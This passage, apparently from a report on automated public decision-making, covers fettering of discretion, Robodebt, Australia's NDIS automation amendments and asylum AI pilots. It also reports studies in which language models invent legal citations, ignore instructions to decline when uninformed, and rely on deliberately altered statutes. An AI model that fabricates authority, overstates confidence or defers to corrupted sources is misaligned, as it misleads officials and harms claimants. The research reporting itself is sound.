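**Germany.** Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely automatically only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is the freedom German courts leave an authority to judge how certain concepts apply to the facts, as an examiner does when marking a paper.

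A vague word in a statute does not by itself create such a margin. German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague term means and treat it as having one right answer. Section 35a would therefore let software apply a term like "suitable housing" if another provision allowed it, even if the software applied it badly. Because section 35a is part of an ordinary statute, a later Act can permit more automation for a particular scheme.

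Section 24 of the same Act would help the tenant whose employer went bankrupt. It requires an authority that issues decisions automatically to take account of facts a person puts forward, if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not have found them.

**Finland.** Section 53e of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023, limits automated decisions according to the content of the case more than the type of power. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it contains nothing that, in the authority's advance judgement, needs case-by-case consideration. Otherwise, an official must first assess the parts that need it, and the system may then do the rest. The system must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up from the applicable law and its own advance consideration. The person affected must also be able to ask the authority,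 free of charge, to correct the decision, unless it gives them everything they asked for.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews bills before they become law, upheld a provision in a data-protection bill that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It did so because of the safeguards. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If the person appeals to the authority, it may not rely on the algorithm alone to decide the appeal. It may not use sensitive data, such as health records, in any decision made by an algorithm alone.

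The Council then added its own requirement that an authority control the system, and how it changes, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the system treated their case. It therefore held that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This is narrower than the ban on machine learning that people often describe. The rent-support model stopped learning when the office finished training it, so the ban on self-revising systems would not rule it out, though the duty to explain might.

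Suppose the office wanted to let software decide without a caseworker, and had to satisfy each of these tests in turn.

| | Whether income is below 20,000 | Whether to grant support for hardship |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, if a legal provision permits it | No, because the director has discretion |
| Finland | Yes, by rules the office wrote in advance, but not by patterns a model found in old files | Only after an official has assessed the hardship |
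| France | Yes, if the office can explain in detail how the system treated this tenant | Not excluded as such, but the office must set the criteria in advance |

The Finnish test depends heavily on the authority's foresight. An office that never thought of fishermen could conclude in good faith that income decisions need no individual consideration. The German test is easier for a court to apply because a judge can usually tell from the statute whether the authority has a choice. It is also cruder because it bars software from granting support even where any director would grant it.

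All these tests apply only to fully automated decisions, so an office can avoid them by having an official decide. The decision may still be unlawful, though, because the rule against fettering discretion also applies to people.

### Why an official may not simply follow the model

The hardship power shows how the argument against fettering works.

1. The Act provides that the director "may" grant support in cases of hardship, so for a given tenant both granting and refusing can be lawful.
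2. Parliament could have written a fixed rule, as it did for ordinary applications. By writing "may", it required someone to consider the tenant's own circumstances.
3. An official who has resolved to follow a fixed rule, whatever the tenant says, does not consider them.
4. That official has not used the power that Parliament gave. The refusal is therefore unlawful, even if proper consideration would have led to the same result.

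The leading English authority is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970 (reported in 1971). A statute said that the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial equipment, and the Board had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on roughly 200,000 gas cylinders at about £20 each, so it got no grant for them. It argued that the policy unlawfully fettered the Board's discretion, but the House of Lords ruled against it.

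Lord Reid thought that a ministry with many similar applications would almost certainly develop a policy, perhaps one precise enough to amount to a rule. He saw no objection to this, provided that the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The ministry had listened to British Oxygen before refusing its application.

The case does not defeat the argument, but it makes step 3 hard to prove. An official can have a policy without having resolved never to depart from it, and whether the official had resolved this depends on what they would have done if the applicant had given better reasons. Another judge, Viscount Dilhorne, also had doubts about requiring individual consideration at all. He saw little point in making the Board consider applications that its policy was bound to defeat, when applicants could ask it to change the policy instead.

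If a ministry may have a £25 rule, one could argue that the director may have a model that her office trained on her past hardship decisions, since the model is only a very detailed guideline. It would treat like cases alike, probably more consistently than she does at the end of a long week, and she would remain free to disagree with it.

The comparison has limits. English law allows the director to look at a prediction, just as it allows her to ask how a colleague usually decides. She has still exercised her discretion if she reads what each tenant has written, treats the recommendation as one consideration, and departs from it when she sees a reason to.

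But British Oxygen could read the £25 rule, work out the likely reason for it (small items cost too much to process), and argue that the reason did not apply to a company that buys cylinders by the hundred thousand. A tenant who learns that the model gave her a 31% chance of "grant" has nothing comparable to argue against. The office could list the factors that lowered the number, but that list would not be a policy with a reason she could dispute.

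New information is an even bigger difficulty. If a tenant writes that she gave up work to look after her dying sister, and the model has no input for that fact, the recommendation will not change. A written guideline would not change either, but an official can see from the text what it leaves out. A recommendation has the tenant's name on it, so it looks like a view about her in particular. An office that always follows the recommendation has stopped listening, in Lord Reid's sense, though its staff may sincerely believe that they consider every case.

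Nobody chose the patterns in the director's old decisions as a policy, the way the Board of Trade chose its £25 threshold, and she might be ashamed of some of them.

How officials use the tool in practice matters more than what the office manual allows. Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman, who concluded in 2021 that a system is inconsistent with a statute granting discretion if, with the system in place, the official can no longer exercise genuine discretion "or does not in practice". An on-screen notice that the director may disagree is therefore not enough, because she must also exercise her discretion in practice.

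### When the software removes an option

Software can also narrow an official's choices before she opens the file. In the United States, disability examiners at the first stage of a Social Security claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through the five steps of the legal test on a series of screens and generates the written explanation that judges later review.

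*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), an opinion article by a data scientist, describes a change to software used by the Social Security Administration. Version 9.0 stops examiners from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a determination, although the agency did not change the regulation. The rule concerns people who can still do heavy work, and it generally points towards finding that they are not disabled.

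The regulation determines whether this took away an option the examiner was entitled to use. If Rule 204.00 can properly direct the outcome in some of the affected cases, the agency has removed a lawful option without amending the law. Otherwise, the program only prevents a mistake. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency thought it was preventing a mistake. Examiners can still refuse a claim by another line of reasoning. Since the blocked rule tends to lead to refusals, some claimants may be better off without it.

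That makes eCAT a hard example, and Talbert considers another one stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the options its risk-assessment software could recommend. Although this changed only the software's recommendations, one study he cites estimated that it cut releases by half.

Still, courts should worry that an examiner's explanation in eCAT contains only the reasoning the program allows. The explanation looks complete, so a judge has no reason to ask why one line of reasoning is missing. If examiners were instead told in writing not to use Rule 204.00, a claimant's lawyer could at least find the instruction and challenge it.

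Talbert would treat a design change as a possible legal rule when officials must use the system in decisions about protected interests such as benefits or liberty, the system limits lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and its output becomes the record that courts review. American agencies usually have to publish such a rule in draft and invite comments. Whether a rule was properly published is a separate question from whether it fetters officials' discretion, so a published rule could still be a fetter.

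A simpler version could easily arise at the rent-support office. Suppose the caseworker's screen has two buttons, "grant" and "refuse", but no way to send a case to the director. A tenant who earns 21,500 and pleads hardship is then refused, and her file looks like that of any other tenant above the limit. The law is clear, because the Act expressly provides for hardship, but whoever designed the screen has removed the director's power to consider it in every case that passes through it.

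### Robodebt

A tool can exceed its authority even when the decision involves no discretion. Calculating an overpaid benefit is mostly arithmetic, but under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government miscalculated overpayments for hundreds of thousands of people.

Australian benefits for students and the unemployed depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office held yearly totals from employers. The Department of Human Services began a pilot in 2015 and an online system in 2016 that compared those totals with the earnings people had reported while on benefits. When the two differed, the department asked the person to explain, sometimes about jobs they had left years earlier. If the person did not supply payslips or other details, the software spread the tax-office figure evenly over the fortnights of the job, recalculated the benefit and treated the difference as a debt.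 Staff had used averaging before, but they had also often used their power to get the real figures from employers.

In an invented example of income averaging, a student benefit pays 500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. A woman works for 13 fortnights at 1,000 each and claims nothing. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly receives 13 × 500 = 6,500. If her employer's record gives no dates, the software spreads her 13,000 income evenly over the year, which is 500 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only 500 − (0.5 × 400) = 300 a fortnight, or 3,900 for the 13 fortnights. The software therefore calculates a debt of 2,600, although she reported everything correctly.

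The government was warned several times about the scheme's legality. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet in early 2015 indicated that no change in the law was needed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, held in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department continued the scheme and did not appeal, although an appeal would have brought the point before a higher body. In 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that the debts were unlawful, and the Department of Social Services never had it finalised.

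Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court over an alleged debt of about $2,750. The tax office had already withheld her refund to help pay it. Once the department obtained her actual fortnightly earnings, it found that she had been overpaid by $1.48. On 27 November 2019 the court declared the demand for payment invalid, because the information before the decision-maker could not show that she owed a debt of that amount. The government consented to the order, so no judge ruled on a contested argument. But by then its own Solicitor-General had advised against the practice, and a week earlier it had announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone.

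In 2020 the government agreed to refund about $721 million. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called it "neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report.

Every debt that rested on averaging alone was unlawful, whether or not the figure was correct. Averaging fails for casual workers and students, but it gives exactly the right debt for a clerk who earned the same every fortnight and under-reported his pay. The clerk's notice was still unlawful, because a yearly total is not evidence of what anybody earned in a particular fortnight, and the department did not know that his pay was steady. It could have asked his employer for payslips and then lawfully claimed the same sum.

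The detectors described earlier look for files unlike the old ones, so they would not have flagged the clerk's file, which is ordinary. An accuracy test might even have reassured the department if most of the people in the sample had steady jobs.

Human sign-off would not have fixed the decisions either. Davy points out in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that debt notices went out with no human involvement in individual cases, and an official might have noticed some of the absurd ones. But an official who divided the same yearly income by 26 would have had no better evidence than the software.

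Robodebt's programmers had written down the averaging step, so a lawyer could compare it with the Act. A model that has learned from caseworkers' decisions to leave out a deduction the law requires also departs from the law, but it has no written step that a lawyer could check.

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Brennan and colleagues report that the government held a consultation in late 2024 but had published no recommendations by May 2026. Meanwhile, Parliament was considering a much broader permission for a single scheme.

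### Australia's disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disability. Amendments that Parliament passed on 19 August 2026 let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs to make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The law treats whatever the program does as the chief executive's own act, so nobody has to look for an officer's mental process, as the court did in Pintarich's case.

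The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" before a program may make an evaluative determination. The instrument lists circumstances in which the determination must always go a particular way, and each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to detect. For example, the answer might always be yes if circumstance A, B, C or D exists, and always no if E, F, G or H exists. The department's practical example is a claim for a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan. A case that fits none of the listed circumstances goes to a person.

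One argument for the change is that the agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day and could not do so by hand. Another is that many of the mental states the legislation requires are trivial. For example, the agency may not pay a claim unless the chief executive is "satisfied" that it arrived in time, which in practice means comparing two dates. If the law banned automating every decision that requires a mental state, a person would have to make each of those comparisons, with no obvious benefit to anyone waiting to be paid.

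The scheme is closer to the Finnish approach than to the German one, since an official decides in advance which cases need no individual consideration. It may also be lawful where an ordinary policy would unlawfully fetter an official's discretion. The rule against fettering depends on what Parliament intended when it granted the power, and here Parliament has expressly allowed the chief executive to fix some answers in advance.

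Brennan and colleagues wrote that the proposal, as introduced in May, was to their knowledge the first in Australian law to explicitly authorise automating discretion. They wanted Parliament to forbid this in general and allow it only where it clearly benefits the person. An article from the same university (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) gave the reason, which is that a discretionary decision has no single right answer to check the computer's answer against. The department replies that truly discretionary circumstances will go to a person anyway. If so, the power will be used more narrowly than its wording allows, and the critics could fairly ask why the wording is so broad.

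The word "always" is important because a case can fit the list and also have a relevant feature that nobody listed. Referral to a person works for cases that fit nothing on the list, but it may not work for these. In the memorandum's example, a program could reject a claim that would take a participant over the funding limit in her plan. A separate provision allows payment above the limit if she has been a victim of fraud, and the department expects a person to make that decision. If the program checks only whether the money has run out, it will reject the claim, and she will have to raise the fraud herself. A cautious chief executive could avoid this by listing only circumstances to which no exception is possible, or by checking for known exceptions first. That would keep the list short, which may be the scheme's best protection.

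Three other features drew criticism or deserve it.

- At present the amendments list four provisions for automation, three of them about payments and the fourth about what goes into existing plans. The minister can add others by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. If an addition involves evaluative determinations, the minister need only be satisfied that it is appropriate. Parliament has no power to disallow the operating procedures themselves.
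- Only the chief executive can replace a computer's decision with a better one under the new power, and she may not delegate it. The department presents this as the highest level of accountability. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, and they point out that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. Ordinary rights of review continue where they already exist.
- The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what she could validly do herself, but a failure to take them does not invalidate the program's decisions. The department's reason is that doubt over thousands of payments a day would harm the people who depend on them. A decision can still be invalid on other grounds, so a court should still be able to strike down a calculation like the one in Robodebt.

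In *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia proposed prohibiting all automated decisions in the scheme. Parliament made smaller changes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) records that the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and that an independent review of the amendments will take place in 2029. The department's summary of the later Senate amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none on automation.

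The amendments became law on 20 August 2026, and the scheme's website, NDIS (2026), lists automation among the changes already in effect. It also tells participants that people will continue to make decisions that are complex, discretionary or require judgement, such as those on plans. This is present policy, but the law would allow the agency to automate more decisions.

These new safeguards do not apply to a program that only recommends, and the memorandum confirms that the agency needs no special authority to use one. Brennan and colleagues describe a planning model announced in 2025. Staff would interview participants but could no longer change the budget produced by an assessment tool called I-CAN. They could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The agency had told reporters that this was not an automated system, because trained assessors would carry out the assessments.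 Brennan and colleagues answered that a human reduces automation only if they have "real power over the outcome".

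## New legal questions and changes in the law

Parliament can give a program legal authority that it lacked, as Australia's did for the disability scheme. It can also change the law so that a tool's previously correct recommendations become wrong overnight, even though the software and the kinds of people applying are the same.

An amendment that is clear to lawyers can still raise a new legal question for a model trained before the law changed. Such questions arise in at least five ways.

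| Form | Example from the rent-support office | Does an authoritative answer exist? |
|---|---|---|
| An amended statute | Parliament excludes disability payments from income | Yes, in the amended Act |
| A new ruling by a higher court | An appeal court holds that student loans are not income, though the office has always counted them | Yes, though lawyers may dispute how far the ruling reaches |
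| A first question under an old text | A woman rents a room from her mother, and nobody has ever asked whether that makes her a "tenant" | No |
| A conflict between norms | The rent-support Act counts all pensions as income, but an older Act on veterans forbids benefit offices to count war pensions | Sometimes |
| Facts that the rule's authors did not foresee | Strangers donate 6,000 through a website for an operation on a tenant's daughter | No |

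If an authoritative answer exists, the office has to add it to the tool. Otherwise, someone with the power to decide the question must answer it, because updating the tool cannot supply an answer that doesn't exist. Lawyers resolve many conflicts between laws with standard priorities: a higher law prevails over a lower one, a later law over an earlier one, and a specific law over a general one. In the pension example, the rent-support Act is later but the veterans' Act is more specific, so these priorities conflict too.

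### Core, penumbra and exceptions that nobody wrote

In a 1958 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. He argued that the rule does not determine the answer in the penumbra, so a judge has to choose one in light of the rule's purpose.

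Ronald Dworkin replied, in essays of 1967 and 1975, that law contains principles as well as rules, and that the principles still bind a judge when the rules don't settle a case. One of his examples was *Riggs v Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The will was valid, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The majority still refused him the inheritance, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges were applying law that already existed. In his view, even hard cases generally have a right answer, though good lawyers may disagree about what it is.

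Palmer was plainly named in a valid will, so his case did not depend on a vague word. It shows that a clear rule can have an unwritten exception. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) mentions the ambulance in the park as a dispute over the word "vehicle". But someone who is certain that an ambulance is a vehicle may still doubt that the rule bars it from reaching an injured child. A programmer can add an exception for ambulances, but not for every case in which a court might accept one.

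Courts accept implied exceptions sparingly, and officials cannot use them to excuse everyone they feel sorry for. For a caseworker, a possible exception is mostly a reason to refer the case. If the rule as written gives a result that its drafters would probably have found absurd, a lawyer should review the case before anyone signs the decision.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports that judges tend to describe only a small minority of their cases as hard, whereas economic models predict that courts see mostly hard cases because parties settle the easy ones. A benefits office decides every application, easy or not, so hard cases are probably a smaller share of its work than of a court's. But one open question can affect thousands of files, as with the energy grant.

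### An amendment that leaves the file unchanged

A tenant has an income of 22,000 a year, of which 4,000 is a disability payment. Under the original Act all of it counts, so she is above the limit of 20,000 and the office must refuse her support. Parliament then excludes disability payments from income from 1 July. Her countable income is now 18,000, and the office must grant support.

The model still recommends "refuse". A detector that checks only the facts doesn't flag the case, because the 50,000 old files include many tenants with the same mix of wages and disability payments. This is the concept shift described earlier. Conformal prediction doesn't help either, because the answers in its 999 past cases were correct under the old law.

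The formula used earlier gives her a 27% chance of "grant". That is uncertain enough for Chow's rule to refer her case if a referral counts as 0.2 of an error, but only because her income happens to be near the limit. A tenant with an income of 27,000, of which 9,000 is a disability payment, also has a countable income of 18,000. The formula gives this second tenant a 3% chance, so the tool recommends refusal with high confidence.

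Checking past decisions would be slow. Suppose the amendment reverses the correct answer in 150 of 10,000 applications. A random sample of 200 files would contain about three of them. If the caseworkers had followed the tool, checkers who only compared its recommendations with the signed decisions would find no errors.

Anyone who reads the amendment can see the problem, so the office needs a way to connect changes in the law to the tool.

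The office stores each provision with the dates between which it was in force, and each application with the date that determines which version applies, which may be earlier than the date of the decision. If the tenant applied on 20 June and the office decides in August, then under the amending Act the old definition may apply to the weeks before 1 July and the new one from 1 July.

A register names the legal provision behind every rule in the tool, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises. For a trained model, the office can instead record that every recommendation depends on the section defining income, and which version of that section applied to each training file.

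When the section changes, the office needs to suspend only the affected recommendations until somebody has corrected and tested the tool. This amendment can only lower a person's countable income, so a correct recommendation to grant remains correct, but a recommendation to refuse someone who receives disability payments may now be wrong. If the form records those payments, the office can find these refusals with a simple filter. Otherwise it has to suspend every refusal.

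The filter should block only the AI's recommendation, because the tenants still need a decision. Caseworkers can do the subtraction by hand. Retraining the model on the old files would help only if the office first worked out what each outcome would have been under the new definition.

Laws are amended often enough to justify this work. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of legal test questions from Thailand, found in legislative records that 567 laws, or 55% of those examined, amended or repealed existing statutes. It also reports on an earlier test by the same team, built on the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of that test's citations were out of date, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. Even a small percentage of outdated citations can matter a great deal to an office if it includes the definition of income.

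The register has a serious gap because some new legal questions arise without any change to the provisions it lists. Parliament created the energy grant in a separate Act and did not change the definition of income, so the register would give no alert. Courts don't list the software their rulings affect either. Somebody has to check whether new Acts and judgments affect the tool, and take it seriously when several tenants raise the same argument.

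### Language models and law that has changed

Early research on legal language models focused on models inventing law. Two Stanford studies from 2024 are usually cited. *Large Legal Fictions* found that general-purpose models gave false answers to legal questions at least 58% of the time, and the second study found that commercial research tools that look up sources gave false answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Those figures describe old models, but newer ones have not steadily improved. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

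A caseworker can catch an invented case by looking it up, but an outdated provision is harder to catch because it once existed and old guidance may still quote it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests this problem with questions about German law whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies. In one of them, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's notice in February 2025. The email is valid because the law had changed on 1 January. Before that, the tenant had to put the objection in writing and sign it.

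Legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 questions that a language model generated. Of the accepted questions, 115 depended on amendments made after the models were trained, and the other 197 depended on older law that still applied to the facts. Models answered from memory, with web search, or with statutes that a program had filtered by the date in the question. The table shows the share of answers with a fully correct outcome, excluding the 84 questions that involved several provisions.

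| Questions and model | From memory | With web search | With statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after training: ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Law changed after training: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older law governs: ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older law governs: Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Older law governs: DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

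The 40% in the first row overstates how well the model did. Many of the questions ask whether something was lawful, so a guess is often right, and none of ChatGPT-5.1's answers from memory to those questions had fully correct reasoning. Even when the model was given the right statutes, only about half of its answers did. This is a problem for an authority that has to give reasons for its decisions. The models were instructed to decline if they lacked the information, but on the 115 questions about recent amendments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined only 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

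Web search was an unreliable remedy. It did much worse on older facts than on recent ones, probably because search engines favour current pages. Filtering by date worked much better, but it required a clear date in the question, and a benefits file may contain a dozen dates. It also required a complete set of old statutes. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so the researchers used a private website.

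A smaller Indian test, reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), had similar results. Three chatbots scored between 80% and 100% on long-established topics in contract law, but on ten cases about a 2018 amendment and later rulings, they got seven, six and five right. Their wrong answers tended to follow the law as it stood before the amendment. Ten cases are too few to show much about the differences between the chatbots.

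AI models make mistakes about court rulings even when given the full text. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full opinions from 236 instances in which the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled its own earlier decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did best, correctly naming every overruled decision in 73% and 71% of instances. The models were also asked whether one named case had overruled another, and the correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and wrongly said no in 55 instances. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time and mostly answered "unknown", which is safer than wrongly saying no. Both models have successors that may do better.

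Supplying a model with sources also creates a risk, because the model may rely on them even when they contain errors. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, built 1,127 questions on how European Union acts repeal, extend or correct one another. They altered some of the texts they gave the models, for example by changing a date. The models tended to rely on the altered texts, and larger models did so more. An office that gives its model a statute database should therefore expect errors in the database to reach its drafts.

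### Questions without a settled answer

Better sources cannot help if the law has no answer yet. A good tool would report that it found no authority, but Demir's tests suggest that many models pick the closest match instead. He took 5,314 passages in which an American court cites a case, removed the description of what that case had decided, and asked models to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 passages, he replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these".

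Six ordinary language models wrongly picked a description in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked one in 30%, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the passages where the right description was on the list. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the wrong citations but sent more passages to a person. Demir used mostly cheap models at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. A missing description also only approximates a question that no court has decided.

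AI models can give different answers to the same legal question when it is one that divides judges. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 American appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models from 2024 which side should win, repeating each question twenty times in identical words. Even with randomness at its lowest setting, Claude 3.5 picked different winners across the twenty runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. An office using such a model could give opposite answers to two tenants with the same problem.

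The office could run every case several times and refer those in which the answer changes. This would catch some open questions but miss many, because a consistent answer is poor evidence that the law is settled. Each of the 500 questions put to Claude 3.5 had divided a panel of judges, yet the model gave the same answer all twenty times on 447 of them. Overall, its answers matched the court's only 53% of the time.

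The quality of the argument also affects which side an AI judge favours. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 split appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. Since the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate would have won half the time if its skill made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

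Judges ought to respond to good arguments, so arguments should have some effect. Suttle and Lillis add that a model that seems hard to persuade may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. But in a benefits office, the authority can have lawyers draft its position once and reuse it, while the tenant writes two lines on a form.

### AI in British asylum decisions

British asylum officers interview a claimant, compare the account with the Home Office's notes on conditions in the country, and write a decision. Those notes can change abruptly. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools that use language models. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches the country notes and summarises what it finds.

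| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Confidence among users surveyed | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 79% confident that the tool reflected the notes accurately |

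The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions, whose size it does not give, and found similar quality with and without the tools. This is weaker evidence for the summaries than it looks, because officers saw only the summaries that technical specialists had approved. The specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Without that check, the same error rate would give officers 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000. The pilot summaries gave no references to the transcript, which made errors harder to trace, and the campaign organisation Open Rights Group says that caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the original.

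Officers using the policy search must open the full country note before relying on it, a safeguard that the summaries lack. But the evaluation does not report how well the tool worked when events had made a note out of date. The pilot ended in December 2024, the month the Assad government fell in Syria. The Home Office responded by pausing decisions on Syrian claims while it reassessed conditions, and resumed them in July 2025. The pause avoided decisions based on outdated information, but it left claimants waiting for seven months.

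By November 2025 every asylum decision-maker had access to the search tool, and the department planned to roll out the summaries fully in the new year, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris (2025), in *Asylum*).

The department has less control over general-purpose chatbots. John Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported in June 2026 that staff had inappropriately used applications such as Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum decision letters and interviews. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers told Tuckett's inspectors that they had dealt with these cases, but *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) does not give the number.

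His July 2025 survey gives a rough idea of how widely officers used AI. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered, 95 had used the policy search, six the summary tool and 38 some other AI tool. The published results don't identify these other tools, so 38 is not a count of improper uses, but it suggests that a register of approved tools would miss some of what officers rely on. The department can suspend its own search tool when a country note changes, but not a chatbot that an officer has opened in another window.

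Tuckett's findings also weaken the claim that the pilots left quality unchanged. The Home Office had measured quality with Calibre, its internal assessment system. Tuckett's inspectors used Calibre records for the year to October 2025 and calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory. The department's own analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. A measure this uncertain could easily miss a modest effect in a small pilot.

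Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees* reports that a legal opinion written for Open Rights Group found some aspects of the tools' use probably unlawful. According to EIN, an information service on immigration law, the lawyers stress that both tools create new text for the officer to consider instead of merely indexing the sources. A legal opinion is a prediction and an argument, and it does not bind the Home Office as a court's judgment would.

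### A perfect prediction of the highest court

Suppose a system could predict the rulings of the country's highest court without error. No court has decided whether the energy grant counts as income. The rent-support director puts the question to the system, and it predicts that the highest court would say no.

There is a good case for treating the question as settled. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, defined the law as prophecies of what the courts will do. By that definition, the director now knows the law. If she counted the grant anyway, she would be refusing tenants on a ground she knew the court would reject, and most of them would never appeal.

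The law professor Eugene Volokh offers a different argument for trusting machines in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He thinks we should evaluate an AI judge by its results, as we would a translator or a doctor, without asking whether it understands anything. In his test, expert evaluators compare a program's written opinions with those of human judges. If the program's opinions persuade them at least as well as the average judge's, he sees no good reason to reject it. Compassion and common sense count in this test because an opinion without them would be less persuasive.

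The imagined system does not meet Volokh's standard, because a bare prediction contains no reasons to assess. Even if the system could write opinions, it might produce two that pass a quality test but favor opposite sides, and the tenants would still need to know which one governs their claims. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked opposite winners. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed only in the weight given to each argument.

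Human judges also write good opinions on both sides of a case, as split appeals show. Courts deal with this by making the majority's answer binding, even on people who find the dissent more convincing. An AI's prediction isn't binding, so another office could ignore it, and a tribunal hearing a tenant's appeal would have to decide for itself.

Accuracy also stops being a guide if the court itself uses the system. If the judges would rule the same way whatever the system predicted, only one prediction would be correct. But if they always follow its prediction, either "the grant counts" or "the grant does not count" would come true. The system's output would then determine the law, and its perfect record could not show that the result was a good one.

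Hart and Dworkin would both object to treating the prediction as law. In Hart's view, if it is unclear whether the rule covers the grant (what he calls the "penumbra"), someone still has to make a choice, and the system only predicts which choice the judges would make. Dworkin thinks there is already a right answer, but the highest court can get it wrong, and a perfect predictor of its rulings would reproduce its mistakes.

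A court also hears both sides before it rules, and publishes reasons that a later party can challenge or a later court can distinguish. The imagined system has received nothing from the tenants. Parliament could fix part of this problem by making the system's answers binding, much as Australia's Parliament now treats a program's act as the chief executive's own. That would give the system legal authority, which it could not gain through accuracy alone, and Parliament would have to defend the choice.

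The director has to give the tenants an answer before a court rules. Officials often take provisional views on open questions, and it would be unreasonable for her to ignore a forecast that is never wrong. She can adopt the forecast's answer as her own reading of the Act, give reasons that a tenant could dispute, and leave the question open for whichever body has the power to settle it.

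## How well officials notice that a recommendation does not fit

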